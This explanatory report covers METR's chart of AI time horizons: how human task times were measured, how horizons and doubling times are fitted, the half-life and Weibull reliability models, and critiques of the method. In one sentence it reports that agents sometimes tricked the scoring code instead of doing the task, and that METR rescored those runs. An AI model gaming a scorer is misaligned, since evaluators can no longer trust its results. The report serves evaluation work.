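# Is AI capability growing exponentially? The dispute over how to read benchmark trends

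## The claim of exponential growth and the chart behind it

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as when it doubles every year from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. Many researchers, forecasters and investors believe that artificial intelligence (AI) capability is growing this way. Since March 2025, their main evidence has been a single chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading companies' AI models. The chart plots each model's release date against the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same tasks. METR first estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

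METR has about 30 staff and is funded mainly by private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, yet AI researchers and Wall Street investors study its chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. Its critics also acknowledge the chart's influence. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks it shows almost nothing of substance, and attacks it because so many people treat it as the bellwether of AI progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says it was for years one of the clearest ways to tell people that AI capability was growing exponentially. Much of the dispute over exponential growth in AI has therefore become about how to read this one chart.

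### Why earlier benchmarks gave no long trend line

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Before METR's chart, companies mostly reported progress as benchmark scores, such as the percentage of math problems solved or legal questions answered correctly. Researchers can't use these scores to distinguish between models when all of them are too weak for the test and score near zero, or when all of them can solve nearly everything and score near 100 percent. The second condition is called saturation. The period between the two, when the scores are useful for comparison, often lasts only a year or two.

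Once a benchmark saturates, someone builds a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones, so the chart becomes a series of short, steep lines that can't be joined into one trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a reader who might have guessed the speech-recognition scores of 2015 from those of 2013, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Forecasting to 2035 is even harder because nobody has yet written the tests that will challenge that year's models.

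The paper that introduced METR's chart contains a neat demonstration of the problem. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran AI models from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, up to the best of early 2025 on three sets of tasks of very different difficulty. These are the average success rates for six of the models, oldest first:

| Model | Steps of a few seconds (SWAA) | Tasks of minutes to hours (HCAST) | Research tasks of about 8 hours (RE-Bench) |
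|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

In the left-hand column, progress appears to more or less stop with GPT-4 in 2023. In the middle column, no progress appears until GPT-4, when a steep climb begins. The right-hand column has hardly changed so far. Each column correctly records results on one benchmark, but none can serve as a record of six years of progress.

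METR's researchers began with the two harder task sets and nine models from 2023 and 2024. They found a doubling about every six months, with very wide error bars. When they kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. No extrapolation from so short a period would have been robust, so they wrote the short tasks to extend the trend back to GPT-2.

### One scale for unlike tasks

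Easy and hard tests can share a trend line only if they are measured on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues used the time a skilled human needs to complete each task. This puts a ten-second task and a five-hour task on one axis, even if they have nothing else in common; *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes time as a "common currency" between them. A model's score is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it would complete in half of its attempts. METR calls this the 50% time horizon.

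The shortest tasks come from SWAA (software atomic actions), a set of 66 that METR wrote. Each is a single, routine step in a programmer's work, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, deciding which team should investigate an alert, or completing one word of code. METR wrote the tasks without running any AI model on them, to avoid biasing the set towards what models find easy or hard.

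HCAST, an existing collection, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person a couple of minutes, to problems such as fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, which take an expert several hours. RE-Bench, also an existing benchmark, added seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each expected to take an expert about eight hours. One of them is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour.

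METR timed people doing the tasks to place them on the scale. For HCAST, these people were contractors with professional experience in the relevant field. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI models while software recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Of roughly 460 attempts, 286 succeeded and passed METR's checks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times, an average suited to quantities that vary by factors. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary mean is 75. When nobody had succeeded at a task under proper conditions, METR estimated the time by hand.

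METR handled the other two sets differently. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web application that could time answers of a second or two. For RE-Bench, people worked for a fixed eight hours and got as far as they could, so METR set the length of every task at eight hours. It counted a model as successful if the model reached the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task.

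Then the models take the same tasks. A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, METR currently runs it six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs per model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps the chart up to date. Code scores every run. Staff then look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring code instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

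### From success rates to a horizon

At this point METR has a long list for each model: a human time for every task, and a success or failure for every run. In general, success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. To turn the list into one number, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

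p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the model completes a given task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the horizon, in the same unit as t. The slope β determines how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The larger β is, the narrower the range of task lengths over which the model goes from usually succeeding to usually failing. The function log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

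The researchers know the task lengths t and the outcomes. They estimate h and β, broadly speaking, by finding the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. A task from a family of n similar tasks counts for less, with weight 1/√n. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

The formula becomes easier to handle in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A little algebra turns it into

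p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Take an invented model that makes 90 attempts at each of four task lengths:

| Human time for the task | Successes in 90 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80 | 89% | 8 to 1 |
| 32 minutes | 60 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 128 minutes | 30 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 512 minutes | 10 | 11% | 1 to 8 |

Each time the task gets four times as long, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so β is 1 and doubling the length halves the odds. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour at 32 minutes and 2 to 1 against at 128 minutes, so they are even at 64 minutes, which is the model's 50% time horizon. For the 32-minute tasks, h/t is 64/32, or 2, which matches the 2 to 1 odds in the table. The model's 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is 16 minutes, where the odds are 4 to 1.

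Real results scatter around the curve, but two features of the invented case also hold for them. First, the horizon is read from a fitted curve, so it can be 64 minutes even though none of the tasks takes 64 minutes. Second, the reading depends on failures. If the model had solved every task up to 512 minutes, the data would show that its horizon was long but give almost no idea how long. METR's method can therefore still saturate. Unlike a percentage score, it allows METR to add longer tasks without breaking the scale, but someone has to keep adding them. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

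Kwa and colleagues adapted the logistic formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to estimate how able a student is and how hard a question is. The usual version estimates both from the answers, so a question counts as hard if able students get it wrong. METR instead sets the difficulty of each task beforehand, as the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and estimates only the model's ability. This gives results in minutes and hours, which anyone can understand, and one model's horizon does not change when METR tests another. But if human time is a poor guide to what AI models find hard, the fit cannot correct the difficulty of a task.

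### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is a second, simpler fit. METR takes the best models of each period, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date, and draws the straight line that comes closest to the points. With logarithms to base 2, which count doublings, the line is

log₂ h = a + d/T

where d is the release date in months from some starting point, a is the value of log₂ h at that starting point, and T is the doubling time: the number of months in which log₂ h rises by 1, which is to say in which h doubles.

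Suppose four models come out seven months apart, with horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes. On an ordinary axis, the steps between them are 4, 8 and 16 minutes, so the line through the points bends upwards. The base-2 logarithms of the horizons are 2, 3, 4 and 5, so on a logarithmic axis the steps are equal and the points lie on a straight line. The doubling time T is seven months. Conversely, a straight line rising on a logarithmic axis shows exponential growth, because equal steps up the axis mean that the quantity is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period.

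Charts of this kind also need the logarithmic axis to make early progress visible. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear axis 30 centimetres high, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-4 would sit less than two millimetres above the bottom. However, the logarithmic axis also makes the step from 6 hours to 12 look no larger than the step from one minute to two.

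Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 3 percent interest grow exponentially and take more than 23 years to double. METR's trend is startling because of its short doubling time. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the unit. In item response theory, a model's ability is log h, the logarithm of its time horizon, and it rose by about the same amount each year over the period of METR's chart. The growth becomes exponential when one converts ability into minutes of human work. That conversion is legitimate, but the exponential claim can be no sounder than the practice of measuring difficulty in minutes.

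### The result of 2025 and its extrapolation

The best model in the paper's main result, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. Across the frontier models from 2019 to 2025, meaning those at or near the best of their time, the horizon doubled about every seven months. One version of the fit gives a doubling time of 207 days, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Kwa and colleagues released the paper in March 2025 and later published it in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

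The researchers then extended the line to a horizon of one month of work, which they put at 167 working hours. After about a month, a new employee has learned enough about a company to start being useful, and the researchers thought that a system able to handle tasks of that length could change society even if it succeeded only half the time. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of the target. At 218 days per doubling, another of the paper's estimates, reaching it would take 4.8 years, until the autumn of 2029. The fuller calculation gave a central date of mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, the date would move to 2027 or even late 2026, but the researchers had little confidence in a trend drawn through seven models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's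 announcement of the results, stated the main extrapolation in a form that was repeated more widely than the interval. It said that in under five years, AI agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

An interval of two years is narrow for a forecast of this kind because it leaves out the possibility that the trend will change and the possibility that success on these tasks won't carry over to others. The authors said those two doubts accounted for most of their real uncertainty. The interval does reflect the limited number of tasks, runs and models, along with some choices in the fitting.

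They also found that an error in the slope of the trend line would change the forecast far more than an error in its level. If every horizon in the data were twice as long as it should be, AI would reach month-long tasks one doubling later, a delay of about seven months. If the doubling time were actually twice as long as estimated, the delay would be a further 4.8 years.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about one working week.

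### What the larger conclusions need

The fitted line summarizes how certain models did on certain tasks. People draw much larger conclusions from it: that AI will soon do projects that take a person months, that most office work will follow, and that AI will take over AI research itself. Each of these conclusions depends on a chain of further premises, and a reader may accept some and reject others. The difference between level and slope helps in judging how much a weak premise matters. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor shifts a forecast by months, whereas one that grows as tasks lengthen, or as models improve, changes the slope and can shift the forecast by years.

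1. The number means what people take it to mean. Many read a horizon of two hours as the time an AI model can work unattended, or as a promise that it can do whatever a person does in two hours. METR rejects both readings.

2. Human time measures how hard a task is for an AI model. The logistic fit goes further and assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without that assumption and found a stretch of the scale where it does not hold.

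3. The tasks are representative. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and code can score them all, which already sets them apart from a good deal of the work that people in those same fields do.

4. The curve is exponential and will continue. Kwa and colleagues themselves point out that the early part of an S-shaped trend, one that later levels off, looks very much like an exponential.

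5. The figures are precise enough to carry the argument. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee reports.

6. The gains carry over to real work, where goals are often unclear, other people are involved and nobody has written a scoring script. Naam accepts the chart as a record of benchmark performance and breaks with it here, on the strength of data from inside OpenAI and Google.

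7. Forecasts may be built on the trend. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, in words that Witkin quotes in order to dispute them. A benchmark can be the best available and still be too weak for the purpose, and a forecast that extends the line to tasks of months or years needs all six of the other premises to hold at lengths where METR has no tasks.

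## What a time horizon says about working time and reliability

A 50% time horizon of 16 hours can be misread as meaning that an AI model works for 16 hours before its performance declines. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, told readers in May 2026 that AI had been doubling the time it can "stay on task" roughly every seven months. METR staff have tried to correct such readings. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that people were reading too much into the graph. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, quotes her and adds that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, gave the fullest list of corrections in a January 2026 note for METR.

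### Whose hours, and on which tasks

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, and the calculation doesn't include the agent's running time. According to METR's page for the chart, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in a few hours.

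METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

An AI model's time horizon also varies with the kind of task, and the one on METR's chart mainly describes self-contained software work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. As Kwa summarizes the results, horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but those for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about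 two minutes. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73 percent of them, and the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40 percent. Yet AI could already find information quickly in texts that most people would need days to read.

Even in software, the time a task takes people doesn't always predict how well models do on it. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

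The chart does not measure AI's ability to take over all human jobs, and Thompson lists the belief that it does as the first myth. Apart from the limits of the tasks, one reason METR gives is that the people it timed had little context, like a new hire or a freelancer on the first day, so an 8-hour task may take much less than a day for someone who already knows the project.

These gaps make longer horizons harder to interpret. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that AI can carry out a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. He thinks the question has no right answer because METR had no tasks in which an agent and a person exchange several messages.

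### What success half the time amounts to

A 50 percent success rate could mean that a model always completes half of the tasks and never the others, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR found a pattern between these two when its agent running GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. A model's repeated runs on a task all agreed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

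Trying again won't help with a task that the model never completes, but a user who has learned from experience which tasks it always completes can delegate those with far more confidence than the 50 percent figure suggests. METR's chart doesn't show in advance which tasks are which.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about generative AI, objects to the 50 percent success threshold. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned it in May 2025 in *The latest AI scaling graph*, though they praised the care that went into METR's tasks. A year later, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, and some observers worried that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at 50 percent, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 percent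 and even more at 95 percent. He considers unreliability the key problem with generative AI and argues that a graph with a 50 percent threshold doesn't address it at all.

Marcus is right about what the headline time horizon leaves out, and Kwa largely agrees. Kwa writes that people can't necessarily hand an AI every task shorter than its time horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, namely those where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent may need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex, and each will take longer to fix.

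METR also publishes an 80% horizon for each model, so "at all" is too strong. How much information this adds to the 50% horizon depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### Failure at a constant rate

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a very simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If it is constant, the chance of success halves over a certain length of task, then halves again over the next equal length, just as the remaining part of a radioactive sample does. The half-life is the 50% time horizon h, so the chance S of completing a task of length t is

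S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

To find the horizon for some other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

Dividing ln 0.8 (−0.223) by ln 0.5 (−0.693) gives 0.322, so the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon. As a rough check, an agent with an 80% chance of getting through one stretch has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, chance of getting through three in a row. For the 99% horizon, ln 0.99 is −0.01005, so the factor is 0.0145, or about 1/69, which Ord rounds to 1/70.

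The factors also determine how long a stricter horizon takes to reach the length of today's 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, a horizon 0.322 times as long as today's 50% horizon needs about 1.6 doublings, or 11 months, to reach that length.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Delay at one doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 11 months |
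| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 19 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/700) | 66 months |

Beyond 99 percent, each extra nine divides the horizon by ten and adds almost two years.

An attractive explanation for the half-life model is that a long task is a chain of steps, and failure at any step ruins the whole task, so the risk of failure grows with each step. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of completing both days. The explanation would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

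Ord presented his model as an approximation. It matched METR's success rates about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one adjustable number per AI model instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his model's prediction of 0.322, given the noise.

The human results fitted a constant hazard rate less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord's paper gives the predicted figure as 6.25 percent, apparently by mistake. People may be better than AI systems at repairing earlier errors. Ord also pointed out that the data mixed people of different ability, which would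 by itself make success fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

### Later tests of the half-life model

Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, fits the half-life model less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's first task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289, or 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

Uncertainty in the 50% figure alone could account for a good part of the gap, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But the half-life model soon ran into trouble with other AI models too. In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalization of the half-life curve:

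S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape κ controls how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when κ is 1, falls when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. Newer AI models failed less often overall, but their κ showed no clear trend.

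Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that the better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a more flexible curve always fits better, but that every AI model had a κ significantly below 1. This means the models are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and more reliable on very long ones. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon instead of 0.32 times, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon instead of a seventieth.

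Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. He had expected its κ to be closer to the human value because its 80% horizon was short, but Hamilton's fit gave it a κ like that of other AI models. He suspected that noise explained the mismatch.

But a curve of this kind can fall even if an agent's risk of failure on each task stays constant as it works, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails on half of the tasks of each length, and fails on the other half at a constant rate, with a half-life of one hour. It completes 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 percent of two-hour tasks and 56 percent of three-hour tasks. From these averages, a quarter of attempts seem to fail in the first hour, a sixth of the remainder in the second and a tenth of the remainder in the third, so the hazard rate appears to fall even though it is constant on every task.

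Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that no logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length, however precise, can rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding in one attempt at a comparable two-hour task. The horizon for two successes should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. It should be shorter than half if the rate falls during a task, and longer if the rate rises.

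Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no AI model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the second release, it did so for nine of ten strong models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. Even a clear result could instead arise because longer tasks get harder for AI faster than their human times increase.

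The average curve is enough to predict success on a randomly chosen task, and the half-life model's factors are too generous whatever causes the agent to fail. The cause matters more to someone trying to make agents reliable. If errors accumulate, a person who checks the work every hour can catch them early, but if certain tasks are beyond the agent from the start, the checks will only reveal the failure sooner.

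### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% time horizons to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which shows how quickly extrapolation goes wrong. METR reads both horizons off the same logistic curve, so the two figures determine that curve. The odds of success are even at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, so (289/27)^β = 4 and the slope β is 0.585. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, so the task must be shorter than 289 minutes by a factor of 99^(1/0.585), or roughly 2,600.

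| Curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Logistic curve through METR's two figures | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve through the same two figures | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Logistic curve if the 80% figure were twice as long | 289 minutes | 54 minutes | 67 seconds |

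Kwa says that the error bars on METR's horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. In the last row, a factor of two at 80 percent becomes a factor of ten at 99 percent. The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, each fitting better for seven of the language models. Yet Ord reports that the Weibull predicts a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic does. Neither the seven-second horizon nor the four-minute one is therefore a finding about Claude Opus 4.5.

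Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. METR's enlarged suite had 228 tasks in total, and more runs on the existing tasks wouldn't solve the problem. Almost all the tasks would also have to work correctly. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect AI model would score 98%, and METR would have to put the model's 99% horizon at zero.

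The 80% horizon is better supported, but it isn't an independent measurement. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect where it crosses 80 percent. The invented model from the previous section had a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16. Suppose its successor does equally well on the two shorter sets of tasks and better on the longer ones, with 40 successes out of 90 at 128 minutes instead of 30, and 25 at 512 minutes instead of 10. A new fit raises the 50% horizon to 107 minutes but lowers the 80% horizon to just under 15, even though the successor does at least as well at every task length. Kwa says that a more flexible curve would be better, but that METR had too few tasks to fit many more numbers. He adds that the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought.

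Other statistical methods give very different 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. At high success rates, the harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this reduced the 80% horizon from METR's 15 minutes to 0.8 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% figures were roughly ten times too long. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, because METR fits it to every task at each length, and Moss withdrew part of the criticism.

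A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought Moss's horizons were so much shorter because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates, so errors in the estimates looked like differences in difficulty. The 80% horizon is therefore far more uncertain than the interval around any one method's estimate suggests.

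### When a stricter bar changes the argument

The usual reply to Marcus is that requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizons but doesn't change how fast they grow. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. Even Witkin accepts that the two have improved at similar rates. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which puts them 14 to 18 months behind at 207 days per doubling.

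If growth stays exponential, Moss expects AI models to reach month-long tasks at 50% success in September 2028. Under his own estimate of the 80% horizon, which is the most pessimistic one, they reach such tasks at 80% success in October 2030. The two-year difference matters little to someone asking whether AI will be able to do these tasks within the next decade.

Success rates matter a great deal to someone deciding what to delegate now. An agent that succeeds at each task 80 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of completing ten in sequence with no checks in between. At 99 percent per task, the chance is 90 percent. Where the user can quickly test the work, as with much code, even a 50 percent success rate can be useful, because the user can discard the failures. Where checking takes almost as long as doing the work, or one mistake costs more than the saved labour, the same agent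 may be worthless, so for these uses the current time horizon matters as much as how fast it is growing.

The reply also has less support above 80 percent. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it infers this from the similarity between the 50% and 80% trends and hasn't measured it. Claude Opus 4.5 gives some reason for caution even at 80 percent, because its 80% horizon on the first suite was almost 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon, well outside the earlier range of four to six. This is only one model, but if the ratio kept widening, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. Naam claims to see such slower growth in 80% horizons on OpenAI's own research tasks, which are a different set of tasks.

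With a constant ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons, the delay between them stays constant only if the doubling time does. In the half-life model, the 50% horizon is 70 times the 99% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. Six doublings take two years if each takes four months, three and a half years if each takes seven months, and twelve years if each takes two years. If the 50% horizon levelled off at a 40-hour week, the 99% horizon would never rise above 35 minutes.

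## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon at any success rate measures ability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. Human time and difficulty for models were strongly related on METR's first set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared each task's average success rate across models with the logarithm of its human completion time, and a straight line accounted for about four-fifths of the variation. Critics dispute both the claim that time measures difficulty and the way METR obtained the times.

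### Long but easy, short but hard

The graph METR used to publicise its results in 2025 marked familiar tasks on the time axis: 15 seconds for answering a question, 2 minutes for counting the words in a passage, 11 minutes for finding a fact on the web. Marcus and Davis object that none of these activities has a fixed length. The time a person needs to count words depends on the length of the passage. A simple Unix program has counted words almost flawlessly for decades, but early versions of GPT failed on passages of a dozen words. A question may take seconds or hours, depending on the reasoning it needs and what the person already knows. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years, so Marcus and Davis ask where songwriting should go on the axis. Deborah Raji, who studies how researchers evaluate AI models, also disputes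 that a task must be harder because it takes longer.

Marcus and Davis conclude that GPT-4's four-minute horizon is arbitrary. They think one could assemble two reasonable collections of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 scores 50 percent, one where people need 30 seconds per task on average and another where they need 20 minutes.

In METR's own experiments, too, human completion time did not always match how difficult a task was for models. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of research papers. Kwa and colleagues made a messier version that scrambled the file names and didn't say which report held the answer. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34 percent to 50. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the file had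 a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the misleading clue, it searched more widely. Among tasks of similar length, two of the hardest for the models required them to work out a hidden function while limiting how often they probed it.

A scale can be useful despite exceptions like these. Age predicts reading ability well across a school even though some eight-year-olds read better than some ten-year-olds, and METR's fit requires only a similar regularity. Marcus and Davis are right that a horizon applies to a particular collection of tasks, and METR's very different horizons for software and visual computer use confirm this. Their argument is weaker against the trend, because METR tests old and new models on the same collection. A different collection that raised GPT-4's horizon fivefold might well raise its successors' horizons too.

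But the exceptions are partly systematic. After Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of task length, the remaining differences in success had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so the same tasks tended to be unexpectedly easy or hard for different models. Human time doesn't capture something that makes tasks difficult for AI models in general. Outside software, it can be almost useless as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found little relation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that other researchers found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

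### How METR timed people

According to Witkin, METR recruited the people who did the HCAST tasks primarily through its employees' professional networks. The 140 participants made 563 attempts across the whole HCAST collection, about four each. Kwa and colleagues report that participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin calculates that the original chart rests on roughly three successful attempts per task, many by the same individuals. He thinks nobody can generalize from so few people, all recruited from one social network, to software engineers, let alone to "humans".

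The sample was small partly because timing experts is expensive. In a discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher said that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people and had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Nguyen and Fithian report that tasks in the enlarged suite of 228 typically had four attempts each, and that 29 percent of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

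Averaging only the successful attempts tends to make long tasks look too short. The *Notes* illustrate this with two imaginary tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours, so the average includes only people who finish within that time. The two tasks therefore get about the same average, although the second usually takes far longer.

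Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may make their times for the longer tasks too low, since often fewer than half of the attempts at those tasks succeeded. They left out failures because many had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a mismatch between the person's expertise and the task. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), adds that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make the times about 25 percent longer.

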